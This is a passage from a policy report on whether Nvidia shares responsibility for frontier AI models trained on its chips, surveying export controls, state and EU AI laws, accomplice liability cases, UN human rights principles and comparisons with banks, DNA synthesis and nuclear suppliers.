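8. If Nvidia also learned that the model was for Chinese military intelligence, the catch-all controls would apply too. They would apply even if the start-up were renting only 100 chips.

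If the neocloud signed up the start-up six months after delivery, the neocloud would have to get the licence for the new use. Nvidia would have broken the rule only if it had known about the plan when it sold the chips.

If the tenant is instead a French laboratory with the same plans, Nvidia still needs a licence for Malaysia, but the remote-access requirement no longer applies. If the laboratory's data centre is in Norway, Nvidia probably needs no licence. Nvidia has no duty in any of these cases to ask whether the developer will test its model for dangerous abilities.

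BIS justifies the rule partly by the dangers advanced models might pose, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. These are close to the hazards in Nvidia's own framework for models. But like the earlier export controls, the rule restricts who gets the compute and doesn't regulate how carefully they train models with it.

The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a cloud company in Texas could apparently rent the same 1,000 chips to the same start-up without a licence. This gap reflects the limits of BIS's authority, which is clearest when chips cross a border or change hands abroad. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access itself (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security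 Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). Nvidia said in November that it would support legislation of this kind.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also attach conditions to individual licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is the January rule that reopened sales of the H200 to China. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* lists what an applicant has to provide, including a description of how it will verify customers and stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. So chipmakers already have to explain their customer checks to the government to make some sales. BIS could ask about safety testing on the same form, though it would need a legal basis for refusing a licence over the answer.

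### State laws on AI safety

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of frontier models. Three states have passed their own laws, all of which regulate developers.

| Law | When it takes effect | Notable duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
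| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The law puts no duty on the company that made or rented out the chips used for the training. Its most direct provision on computing infrastructure is a plan for CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers.

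Nvidia easily passes the revenue test. If it trained a Nemotron model with more than 10^26 operations, it would count as a large frontier developer under California's SB 53 and would have to publish a framework for that model. It would still have no duty to assess what its customers train. In this respect the law has the same scope as the Seoul commitments, which it partly makes legally binding.

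It is reasonable to start with the developer, because it knows the most about its model and can change it. If a laboratory in California trains a model on rented Nvidia chips, the state can question the laboratory without going through Nvidia. A duty on suppliers would help more when a developer conceals a training run or is outside the state's reach. It would also help if the state wanted to know about a run before it finished.

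### California's vetoed rules for computing clusters

California came close to regulating suppliers in 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, which would have put duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster. Before a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
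- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records of the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster
- retain its customer records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly any machines the customer was using to train or run models

At first, a covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Operators who broke the rules would have faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Those fines wouldn't have deterred Amazon, but the attorney general's access to the records might have mattered more.

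The bill defined a cluster as machines with fast connections and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. The definition didn't specify how many bits each operation should have. About 50,000 H100s would be enough in 8-bit arithmetic, where each is twice as fast.

A data centre with the 29,000 H100s of the earlier example could therefore have trained a covered model in 100 days but would not have counted as a cluster. The duties would have applied if the customer had rented the same number of chips inside a larger cluster. This gap would have shrunk as data centres grew.

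The duties would also have fallen on the operator rather than the chipmaker, unless Nvidia itself ran such a cluster for customers. The operator is the better choice for most of these duties, because it knows its customers and can cut off the machines they rent without a kill switch in the chip.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. His objections were about which models the bill covered, and he gave no specific reason for rejecting customer checks. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that left out the duties of cluster operators.

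### The proposed identity checks for cloud companies

In January 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added the reports about training. It also told companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations a second, the same figure that SB 1047 used.

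The Commerce Department took comments on the proposal until April 2024 but didn't finish the rule before Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back, in January 2025. That removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which rested on an older order.

The 2024 proposal and the November 2026 rule would have complemented each other. The proposal covered American cloud companies with foreign customers, even when those customers rented machines in Texas, but mostly required the companies to collect and report information. The 2026 rule can stop a transaction, but mainly abroad. Neither applies to an American laboratory renting chips in America. SB 1047 would have covered such rentals in California.

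### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also regulates the developer. A company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must document it, including the compute used in training. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Nvidia can have these duties for Nemotron models it releases in Europe, but not for the chips that other developers use.

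Article 25 of the Act covers companies that supply "tools, services, components, or processes" for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The supplier and the maker of the system must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. A lawyer could argue that an accelerator inside a medical robot is a component. It is much harder to argue this about the chips used to train a model, because they don't ship with the finished product.

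Even on the broad reading, the supplier would only have to help its customer comply, not judge the customer or refuse a sale. The provision also concerns high-risk uses, not frontier models as such, so the Act appears not to require a chipmaker to assess what a frontier laboratory trains.

### When is a supplier liable for helping?

Courts can hold a company responsible for someone else's wrong if the company aided and abetted it. The leading American case on what counts as aiding and abetting is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2023. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law. The family argued that the companies knew the Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it.

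The law made a company liable for "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The court drew on older cases to interpret this phrase and asked whether the companies had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. It found that they had not, even if they knew that some users were terrorists, because they offered the same services to everyone, had no special relationship with the Islamic State and had done nothing to encourage the attack.

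Suppose criminals use a laboratory's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient's family sues Nvidia. Nvidia is further from the crime than Twitter was, because it supplied the laboratory rather than the criminals. Under *Taamneh*, the family would have to show that Nvidia consciously took part in the attack, and selling the chips used to train the model would be far from enough.

Nvidia is somewhat less passive than Twitter, though. It chooses who gets scarce chips first, invests in some of its customers and sends engineers to help them. These facts would strengthen the claim that its assistance was substantial, but the family would still have to prove that Nvidia knew of the wrong and meant to help with it.

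The court left room for cases in which a seller behaves unusually or sells "dangerous wares". It pointed to *Direct Sales v. United States*, a 1943 criminal case about a drug company that sold morphine by post. One small-town doctor was buying 5,000 to 6,000 tablets a month, when an average doctor needed at most 400 weaker ones a year. The company kept selling and encouraged large orders with discounts. The court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy because the company must have known what the doctor was doing and chose to profit from it.

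A large order for accelerators is weaker evidence of a crime than a large order for morphine, because a company could have many lawful reasons to buy 60,000 chips, while a country doctor has hardly any to buy 60,000 morphine tablets a year. The morphine case would become relevant if Nvidia kept supplying a customer after learning that the customer sold hacking tools to criminals, especially if Nvidia also provided discounts or engineering help.

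In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court applied *Taamneh* to a supply chain more like Nvidia's. Mexico accused American gunmakers of aiding dealers who sold to traffickers. The gunmakers sold mostly to wholesalers, who supplied the dealers, but Mexico argued that the gunmakers should have supervised the dealers and cut off the bad ones. The court unanimously held that failing to do so wasn't aiding and abetting. By the same reasoning, a chipmaker that merely fails to check its server makers' customers isn't aiding those customers.

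### Cisco and the Golden Shield

*Cisco v. Doe* deals with technology built for a particular customer. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued Cisco, an American networking company, in 2011. They alleged that it had designed and customised parts of the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that Chinese police used to find members, whom they then detained and tortured.

The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over serious violations of international law. They also sued Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed. The court held that a company could be liable under the 1789 law if it knew its help would have a substantial effect on the abuses, even if it didn't want them to happen.

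In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether either law permits claims for aiding and abetting. If neither does, foreign victims can't use these laws to sue a chipmaker as an accomplice, whatever it knew. If either does, the next issue is whether knowledge is enough or whether the supplier must have intended the abuse.

Even the appeals court's version would rarely affect a company that supplies a frontier laboratory. The Alien Tort Statute covers wrongs such as torture and genocide, not accidents or ordinary crimes, and Nvidia sells most customers the same chips. Nvidia's legal risk would be greatest if its engineers adapted a system for a government, knowing that the government was using it to find and torture dissidents.

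### Chips in Russian weapons

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the supplier owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the supplier joined in the wrong. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians filed suits in Texas against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser over Russian missile and drone attacks. They alleged that the weapons contained the companies' chips, that the chips had reached Russia through resellers, and that the companies had ignored years of public warnings.

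The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Courts are reluctant to hold a seller responsible for someone else's deliberate attack. The plaintiffs also have to connect a company's carelessness to the weapon that hurt them, which is hard because many of these chips are cheap parts that pass through several dealers. A chip's markings may show who made it, but not which dealer sold it or whether a better check would have stopped the sale.

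These suits matter to Nvidia mainly because of smuggling. If a court decided that repeated public reports of diversion oblige a chipmaker to supervise its distributors, Nvidia would find it hard to ignore the reports about Megaspeed. A lawful sale to a frontier laboratory would be a weaker basis for a suit, because an accelerator that helps train a model is less directly linked to harm than a chip that helps guide a missile. The laboratory makes its own decisions about testing and release, and someone else may misuse the model months later.

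The closest existing doctrine for such a sale is negligent entrustment. It applies when someone supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk driver. To use the doctrine against Nvidia, a victim would need evidence about the particular laboratory, not just general fears about AI. A warning to Nvidia that the laboratory was about to release a model despite knowing it could help people make a biological weapon would be one example.

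As with location checks, learning more can create legal risk for a supplier. If Nvidia asked its customers for their safety test results, it might receive a warning that a victim could later use against it in court. Judges can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but usually only when a company already suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. Civil law therefore gives a chipmaker with no such suspicion little reason to ask.

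## Is a supplier responsible for what its customers train?

A company can have responsibilities that no court enforces. If a customer's model helps criminals shut down a hospital, people may ask whether Nvidia shares the blame and whether it should have taken more care before the sale, for example by finding out how the customer planned to test the model. Most arguments for holding a chipmaker responsible support a duty to take such care much more strongly than they support blaming it for the harm.

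### What Nvidia has already accepted

Nvidia's safety framework leaves out its chips, but its human rights policy covers them. NVIDIA's *Human Rights Policy* (2022) endorses the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard on the subject. Nvidia expects customers to respect human rights when using its products, and it reserves the right to decline business that exposes Nvidia or anyone else to "unacceptable risk of harm". It also promises that if it learns of a concern that a business partner is using its products in human rights abuses, it will restrict or stop business until it has high confidence that this isn't happening. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), a nonprofit that tracks such promises, found that Nvidia still endorsed the UN principles in August 2025.

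These promises are broad enough to cover a laboratory that trains a dangerous model, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens people's right to life. But Nvidia also calls its GPUs general-purpose and writes that it "cannot vet and restrict all potential future uses" of systems that contain them, or monitor those uses in the field. The point about monitoring was more convincing in 2022, before Nvidia offered Fleet Intelligence. In a short statement in May 2024, NVIDIA (2024) again described its products as general-purpose platforms, and added that customers must obey American law and that it acts on any breach of its terms of use that it discovers.

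Nvidia does more for customers who build on its own models. Simkin and colleagues intend Nvidia's model cards to help these customers use the models safely, and Nvidia gives away tools such as NeMo Guardrails, which filters a language model's inputs and outputs. Nvidia doesn't appear to have accepted any responsibility for frontier models that customers train from scratch. Huang came close to rejecting that responsibility when he told the Senate that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies.

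### The case for governing AI through compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the general case for using chips to govern AI. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public, but compute comes from physical machines, which are easier to govern for four reasons:

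- People can detect a large cluster, because it fills a big building and can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes.
- Whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them.
- Officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- A handful of companies control the most important steps in making them.

Governments could therefore use compute to see who is training large models, steer resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. Such rules could leave almost all computing unaffected, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

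They also explain why regulating models after release isn't enough. Running a copy takes far less compute than training the original, so regulators would struggle to find every copy of a stolen or published model. The damage can also spread far beyond the computer running the model, for example if the model designs a virus and people share the design. Fines work badly for harms so large that no company could pay for them, which is a reason to act before training finishes. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) makes the case more briefly and stresses that governing compute is feasible.

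Sastry and colleagues themselves discuss many of the weaknesses. Some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, a number that 29 H100s could perform in 100 days. No chipmaker would notice an order that small. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat using one GPU and $200.

Better algorithms make checks on large orders less effective over time. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year, a model that now takes 100 days to train on 29,000 H100s would need about 3,600 for the same period in three years, and many more companies could afford it. The checks would then delay the spread of an ability rather than prevent it. They would still apply to the most capable new models, as long as developers kept using more compute to stay ahead.

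Later critics have added to these doubts. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers increasingly improve results by using more compute each time a model answers, which makes training compute a poorer guide to what a model can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure, and favored making society more resilient to misuse instead.

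Hooker's and Ord's criticisms apply most strongly to a rule that treats every model trained with more than some number of operations as dangerous, and less strongly to a supplier that uses the size of an order only to decide whom to question. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to refusing chips to most developers, but much less to asking developers to test their models.

None of this shows that a chipmaker is morally responsible for its customers' models. Sastry and colleagues write mainly for policymakers, and they disagree about which measures, if any, are desirable. They suggest that regulators write the rules and cloud companies enforce them. Ideally, cloud companies wouldn't decide for themselves who gets compute, because profit would tempt them to approve too many customers. Nvidia faces the same temptation, so the arguments for governing compute mostly support public rules.

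### Contribution and foresight

The simplest argument for a supplier's responsibility is that the training couldn't happen without the chips. This argument assumes that anyone who supplies something necessary for a harm shares responsibility for it. Chips are certainly necessary, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) groups chipmaking with data centres and cloud services as infrastructure that nearly all AI depends on.

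Supplying something necessary for training does not by itself make a company responsible for the model. Besides chips, training needs electricity, cooling water and the machines that ASML sells to chip factories. If supplying any of these were enough, the local power company would share the blame for every model trained in its area. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) places chip designers far upstream, with cloud companies between them and the developers. An accelerator is more closely connected to AI than electricity is, but holding a chipmaker responsible still requires more, such as evidence of what the company knew.

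A supplier that can foresee a customer doing something dangerous should take care before helping. Nvidia can't plausibly claim to be unaware that frontier models may be dangerous. Its own framework lists cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among their possible hazards, and the company often knows when a large order is for a frontier laboratory.

Nvidia could answer that it can foresee the training but not the harm. It doesn't know which laboratory will make a serious mistake, and a large order from a cloud company may have nothing to do with frontier training. This is a good defence against blame, but it doesn't excuse Nvidia from asking its customers questions.

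The earlier order of 12,600 B200s cost about $500 million, so a careful safety review costing $1 million would add 0.2% to the price. If one review in a hundred led a laboratory to repair a serious fault, each repair would cost $100 million in reviews. That would be worth spending to fix a fault that could let someone disable a country's hospitals, but not one that would only make a chatbot rude. The argument from foresight therefore still holds for customers that Nvidia knows, or could easily find out, are training frontier models.

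### Influence and profit

A passer-by who can easily pull a drowning child out of a pond should do so, even if someone else pushed the child in. Similarly, Nvidia might have a duty to prevent harm simply because it can. It has few competitors, customers wait for its newest chips, and it has invested in several of the laboratories.

However, Nvidia's influence is less certain than the passer-by's. Nvidia could make a laboratory promise to run tests, but the laboratory might run them badly. A company with plenty of Google's chips might ignore Nvidia's demands. So how much Nvidia ought to do depends on how much it can achieve with each customer. The argument still gives Nvidia a reason to use whatever influence it has, but it doesn't make Nvidia responsible for a harm it couldn't have prevented.

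The argument from profit starts from the idea that a company should help pay to reduce a risk it earns money from. Suppose Nvidia and a laboratory each make $200 million from a deal that exposes other people to an expected $50 million of harm. Unless someone makes them pay, neither has to count that $50 million when deciding whether to go ahead.

Senators have accused Nvidia of putting profit first, though over China rather than AI safety. Elizabeth Warren said in her opening statement on 3 December 2026, quoted by Decoding Fox News, that Huang had boosted Nvidia's profits by risking national security. She also wants to rein in unlimited AI development but treated that as a separate matter. Tim Scott told the hearing that "Profit will never come before patriotism", as Mollman reported.

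Profit alone is a weak reason to blame a supplier for what a laboratory trains, because the laboratory's caterer profits too. It is a better reason to make a supplier pay for safety checks. Nvidia earns far more from a large training cluster than the caterer earns from meals, and it can easily afford to review its biggest orders.

### Acting where a few companies supply everyone

Suppose a thousand developers could train a dangerous model, but all of them must get their chips from five suppliers. A regulator might never hear of a small, secretive developer, but that developer still couldn't train anything large without a supplier. Sastry and colleagues note that governments already control the ingredients of some dangerous technologies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, covers both chemical weapons and the chemicals that people can turn into them.

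The same concentration makes mistakes more harmful. If one developer misjudges a risk, others can do better, but a bad test adopted by a dominant supplier affects most of the industry. Suppliers' checks would also miss small models and copies of models that someone has already trained.

For the very largest training runs, this is still the most convincing of the five arguments for responsibility. It depends only on suppliers being a practical place to check, so it doesn't require proof that Nvidia did anything wrong. It supports government rules at least as well as voluntary commitments. But no American law requires a chipmaker to ask about safety testing, so a voluntary commitment could be useful until one does.

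### General-purpose chips and hidden training

Nvidia's main defence is that its chips are general-purpose. The same chip can forecast the weather, search for new medicines or train a model that writes malicious software. It would be unreasonable to hold Nvidia responsible for everything people do with millions of its chips.

But an order can show what a buyer plans to do with a general-purpose product. A hardware shop can sell fertiliser to gardeners without asking questions, but it should ask some if a customer with no garden wants ten tonnes. A frontier laboratory that orders 29,000 accelerators has usually said publicly what it intends to build. The general-purpose defence is therefore a reason not to make chipmakers vet every buyer, but it doesn't excuse them from questioning the few who openly train frontier models.

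Nvidia also can't see inside the training or judge the result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that no single company controls an entire AI supply chain, so placing every duty on one company makes it liable for things it can't know or control.

This is a strong objection to making Nvidia guarantee that its customers' models are safe, but a much weaker one to asking Nvidia to find out whether a laboratory has a safety framework and whether independent testers have access to its models. Nvidia could hire specialists to judge the answers. Its human rights policy already provides for independent research when it doesn't know enough about a potential customer, though only to avoid prohibited sales.

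Many technology companies sell through partners. BSR's *Best practices for human rights due diligence in tech sales channels* acknowledges that these sellers often don't know who the final users are or what they do. BSR, which advises companies on social responsibility, concludes that sellers need their partners to check users too. Nvidia could ask cloud companies to check their largest tenants.

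### The developer's responsibility

State AI laws put their duties on the developer, and there is a good moral reason to give it the main responsibility too. The developer can stop training when it finds a problem, while Nvidia may learn about it months later from the news.

Supplier checks might also make developers careless. A laboratory might treat Nvidia's approval as proof that its own safety work was good enough, and after an accident each company could blame the other.

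However, one company can be responsible without making another less so. If a garage rents out a car with faulty brakes and the driver speeds, the garage is responsible for the brakes and the driver for speeding. Nvidia could likewise be responsible for ignoring a warning about a laboratory, while the laboratory remained responsible for testing its model. The argument about the developer therefore supports giving the developer most of the work, but not excusing the supplier entirely.

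### Would refused buyers go elsewhere?

If Nvidia turned away a careless laboratory, the laboratory might buy from Google or AMD and train the same model. Nvidia would then lose a sale without making anyone safer. Sastry and colleagues warn that strict controls also encourage customers to move to countries with weaker rules and encourage other suppliers to build chips beyond the regulator's reach.

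The risk that laboratories would switch to another supplier depends on what Nvidia asks for. Changing chips is slow, so few would leave over a month of required tests, but more might if Nvidia demanded control over what they could release. This risk is therefore a strong reason not to refuse sales or impose harsh conditions, but only a slight reason not to impose modest ones.

The existence of another seller also doesn't always excuse a sale. A pharmacist who knows that a customer plans to poison someone shouldn't sell the poison, even if the shop next door would. Cases involving frontier training are rarely that clear. When Nvidia has only a vague worry about a laboratory, it can reasonably consider whether refusing to sell would achieve anything. But if it had solid evidence that a laboratory was ignoring a catastrophic danger, it should stop supplying that laboratory, even if a competitor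 might step in.

### Should Nvidia decide who may build AI?

A company that supplies most of the world's AI compute could do a lot of damage by choosing its customers badly. Suppose Nvidia owns part of one laboratory, and Nvidia's staff decide that a rival laboratory's safety tests are inadequate. Even if they are right, the rival has good reason to suspect that they are protecting Nvidia's investment. Nvidia could also use safety as an excuse to punish customers who buy chips from AMD.

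Requirements can favour large companies even when nobody abuses them. A $5 million safety assessment would hardly matter to OpenAI but could bankrupt a start-up. Sastry and colleagues report similar worries about government licences for large training runs, including the risk that powerful companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out.

Nvidia already decides who gets scarce chips first, so the market isn't neutral now. But choosing customers for commercial reasons is different from claiming to know whose AI is safe. Of the five objections to responsibility, this one most limits what a safety commitment should contain. Nvidia shouldn't have broad discretion to refuse laboratories it considers dangerous. It could instead publish the same conditions for every customer above a certain size, let outsiders judge whether customers meet them, and allow appeals.

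### The UN Guiding Principles

The Guiding Principles are more useful than a simple choice between responsible and not responsible, because they distinguish three kinds of involvement in a harm. OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, explained the differences in a 2017 note about banks:

| Involvement | Test | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own actions are enough to produce the harm | Stop, and repair the harm |
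| Contributing | Its actions or failures to act make it more likely that someone else will do harm | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm, and help to repair it |
| Directly linked | A business relationship connects its product to the harm, but it didn't cause or contribute to it | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, with no duty to repair it |

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) give separate chapters to the state's duty to protect human rights and the company's responsibility to respect them, so a company can't leave everything to the government. Huang's division of labour, in which the government sets policy and Nvidia complies, falls short of this standard, which Nvidia has endorsed. The principles aren't a test of legal liability, however.

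Several of OHCHR's points about bank lending apply well to chips. A loan, like a chip, isn't a problem in itself. But a bank can contribute to harm if it knew or should have known of a risk and did nothing to make its client reduce it. OHCHR judges the bank by its conduct, so a bank that took reasonable steps is normally only linked to any harm its client still causes.

A company can also be linked to a harm through several other companies, so selling through a server maker and a cloud company wouldn't remove Nvidia's link. But the company's product has to be part of that link. If a laboratory used Nvidia's chips only to recommend videos and trained a dangerous model on Google's chips, Nvidia's chips would have no direct link to the harm from that model.

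Suppliers of general-purpose products and services tend to place themselves at the bottom of this scale. According to BankTrack's *How banks contribute to human rights abuses* (2017), a group of large banks published a paper in January 2017 in which they assumed that banks generally don't contribute to harm through their clients. They discussed seven hypothetical cases and didn't count themselves as contributing in any of them. BankTrack reports that John Ruggie, who wrote the Guiding Principles, expressed "deep concern" and replied that several of the cases could count as contribution, depending on the circumstances. Nvidia's emphasis on general-purpose products resembles the banks' position, though its policy on stopping business with abusive partners goes further.

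### Three sales

Suppose a laboratory buys 29,000 H100s, trains a model on them, and fails to stop criminals from using the model to shut down a city's water supply. How far Nvidia was involved depends on what the company did and what it knew about the laboratory.

Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a laboratory with a published safety framework. Nvidia reads the framework, asks whether the laboratory follows it, and finds no serious warning signs. If the laboratory then breaks its own rules and causes harm, Nvidia is directly linked to the harm but hasn't contributed to it. OHCHR gives a similar example of a bank whose client breaks agreed safety standards and the client's own policies. Once the bank finds out, it should use its influence to get the problem fixed. If Nvidia heard that the laboratory had skipped its tests, but Nvidia kept shipping it chips for months without raising the matter,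 Nvidia could move from being linked to the harm to contributing to it.

Many existing frameworks are weak, so Nvidia would have to look at least briefly at what this laboratory's framework requires. But it could reasonably spend less time on the laboratory than on one that had published nothing.

A laboratory without a framework isn't necessarily careless, because a new company may have good tests and no document, but the lack of one is a reason for Nvidia to ask about its testing. If Nvidia asks, gets convincing answers and makes further deliveries depend on the promised tests, it is again probably only linked to any later harm. If it knows that the laboratory is training a frontier model and asks nothing, there is a good case that it contributed to the harm, because it should have known about the risk and did nothing to reduce it.

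Nvidia could object that the dangers in OHCHR's examples are much clearer. In one, a bank finances a building project that is likely to force people from their homes, and anyone can see those homes on a map. It is harder to predict what a model will do before it is trained. This makes contribution harder to establish for an ordinary large model than for a frontier model, where Nvidia recognises severe hazards in its own framework.

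Owning shares in a laboratory doesn't automatically make Nvidia a contributor. But it gives Nvidia more influence, and usually more information, so Nvidia has less excuse for failing to act. Nvidia could raise a safety problem with the laboratory's board or withhold its next payment until the laboratory had dealt with the problem.

The terms of the investment matter more than its size. Ruggie (2016) gives the example of companies whose purchasing decisions encourage suppliers to cut corners on working conditions. Nvidia would do something similar if it paid a laboratory a bonus for releasing a model by June when both knew the safety tests would take until August. It would then be contributing to any resulting harm, even if the laboratory had an excellent framework.

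Nvidia's actual deals are less clear. Its non-binding 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI would have released up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed Nvidia's systems. That would have rewarded building data centres quickly rather than skipping tests, although a laboratory with expensive new machines may feel more pressure to release something.

OHCHR recommends that banks do basic screening of all clients and closer analysis where the possible harm is most severe. For Nvidia, that would mean looking closely at perhaps a few dozen laboratories and cloud companies. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) applies the principles to technology companies and says they should influence their business partners to act responsibly.

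OHCHR advises banks that have too little influence over a client to work with others to gain more, and Nvidia could do the same with its customers. Several banks, for example, can demand the same improvement from a client they all finance. Chipmakers would have to be more careful, because competition law often stops rivals from agreeing whom to supply. A common standard written by a government or an independent body would be safer than a private agreement between Nvidia and AMD.

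### DNA companies, banks and nuclear suppliers

Other industries already check their customers, and writers on compute often compare compute suppliers to them. How well a comparison works depends largely on what the supplier can see about its customers.

| Supplier | What it can see before supplying | What it can see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis company | The buyer and the exact sequence | Usually nothing |
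| Bank | The client's identity and, for a large project, its plans | Payments, and progress reports if the loan requires them |
| Nuclear supplier | The buyer, the equipment and the stated site | Little directly, but international inspectors may visit |
| Web host | The customer's account and payment details | The public website and its traffic |
| Nvidia | The direct buyer, the number of chips and often the end customer | Little, unless the customer shares monitoring data |

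Many companies that make DNA to order check their customers and compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens. If someone orders part of the smallpox virus, the company can see the danger in the order itself. A chipmaker can't do this with an order for accelerators, because the buyer hasn't trained the model yet. The comparison therefore supports checking customers, but it doesn't show that a chipmaker could screen models the way a DNA company screens sequences.

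DNA synthesis also shows how unreliable voluntary checks can be. MIT researchers reported in 2024 that they had used simple tricks to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. These companies could see exactly what they were selling. Nvidia would have less information about what its customers train, so a promise to check customers would need outside testing too.

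Banks are a better comparison for cloud companies than for Nvidia. A bank sees payments as they happen and can freeze an account, much as a cloud company can watch a customer's usage and cut off its machines. A chipmaker can't do either once it has delivered the hardware. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud companies, modeled on those banks use. Sastry and colleagues also compare cloud companies with web hosts, which can shut down the servers behind an illegal drug market.

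Nvidia resembles a bank when it financially backs a customer's data centre, especially as an investor or guarantor. Many banks follow the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for assessing the environmental and social risks of large projects before financing them. For the riskiest projects, an independent expert reviews the client's assessment. A bank can ask whether an engineer has checked a dam without knowing how to build one, and Nvidia could investigate a laboratory's safety plans in the same way.

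Sastry and colleagues develop the nuclear comparison in the most detail. Enrichment plants turn uranium into reactor fuel or material for a bomb, and chips turn data into a model. They compare a single chip to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Both facilities are expensive, hard to hide and reliant on specialised equipment. Some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, whereas between 6 and 59 companies make each of the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

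The comparison is weaker for judging what the plant produces. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and highly enriched uranium has few uses. But the number of operations used to train a model doesn't show whether people will use it to develop treatments or to make pathogens. Radioactivity also helps inspectors detect uranium at borders, but chips aren't radioactive.

An even bigger difference from nuclear weapons is that trained models can be copied. Someone who steals a model's weights can skip the expensive training, whereas someone who steals a bomb's design still has to obtain the uranium, which is the hardest part. A chipmaker could therefore monitor every large cluster perfectly and still fail to keep a dangerous model from spreading.

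In the nuclear system, governments license exports and international inspectors check declared nuclear material, so the system doesn't rely on suppliers' consciences. A company that sells enrichment equipment has to report honestly and watch for suspicious buyers, but it doesn't decide which countries may have nuclear power. Nvidia could have a similar role, providing facts and enforcing conditions that someone else has set.

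## What could a safety commitment covering chips say?

Nobody seems to have published a full safety commitment for a chipmaker. The closest proposals are about cloud companies, exporters and governments. Most of them were not written for chip sales, so this report combines and adapts them into five options for Nvidia.

### Bank-style checks on large computing customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for cloud companies, but only for customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model. It suggests initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. The government would review the threshold regularly and might lower it if algorithms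 improve or raise it if defences improve.

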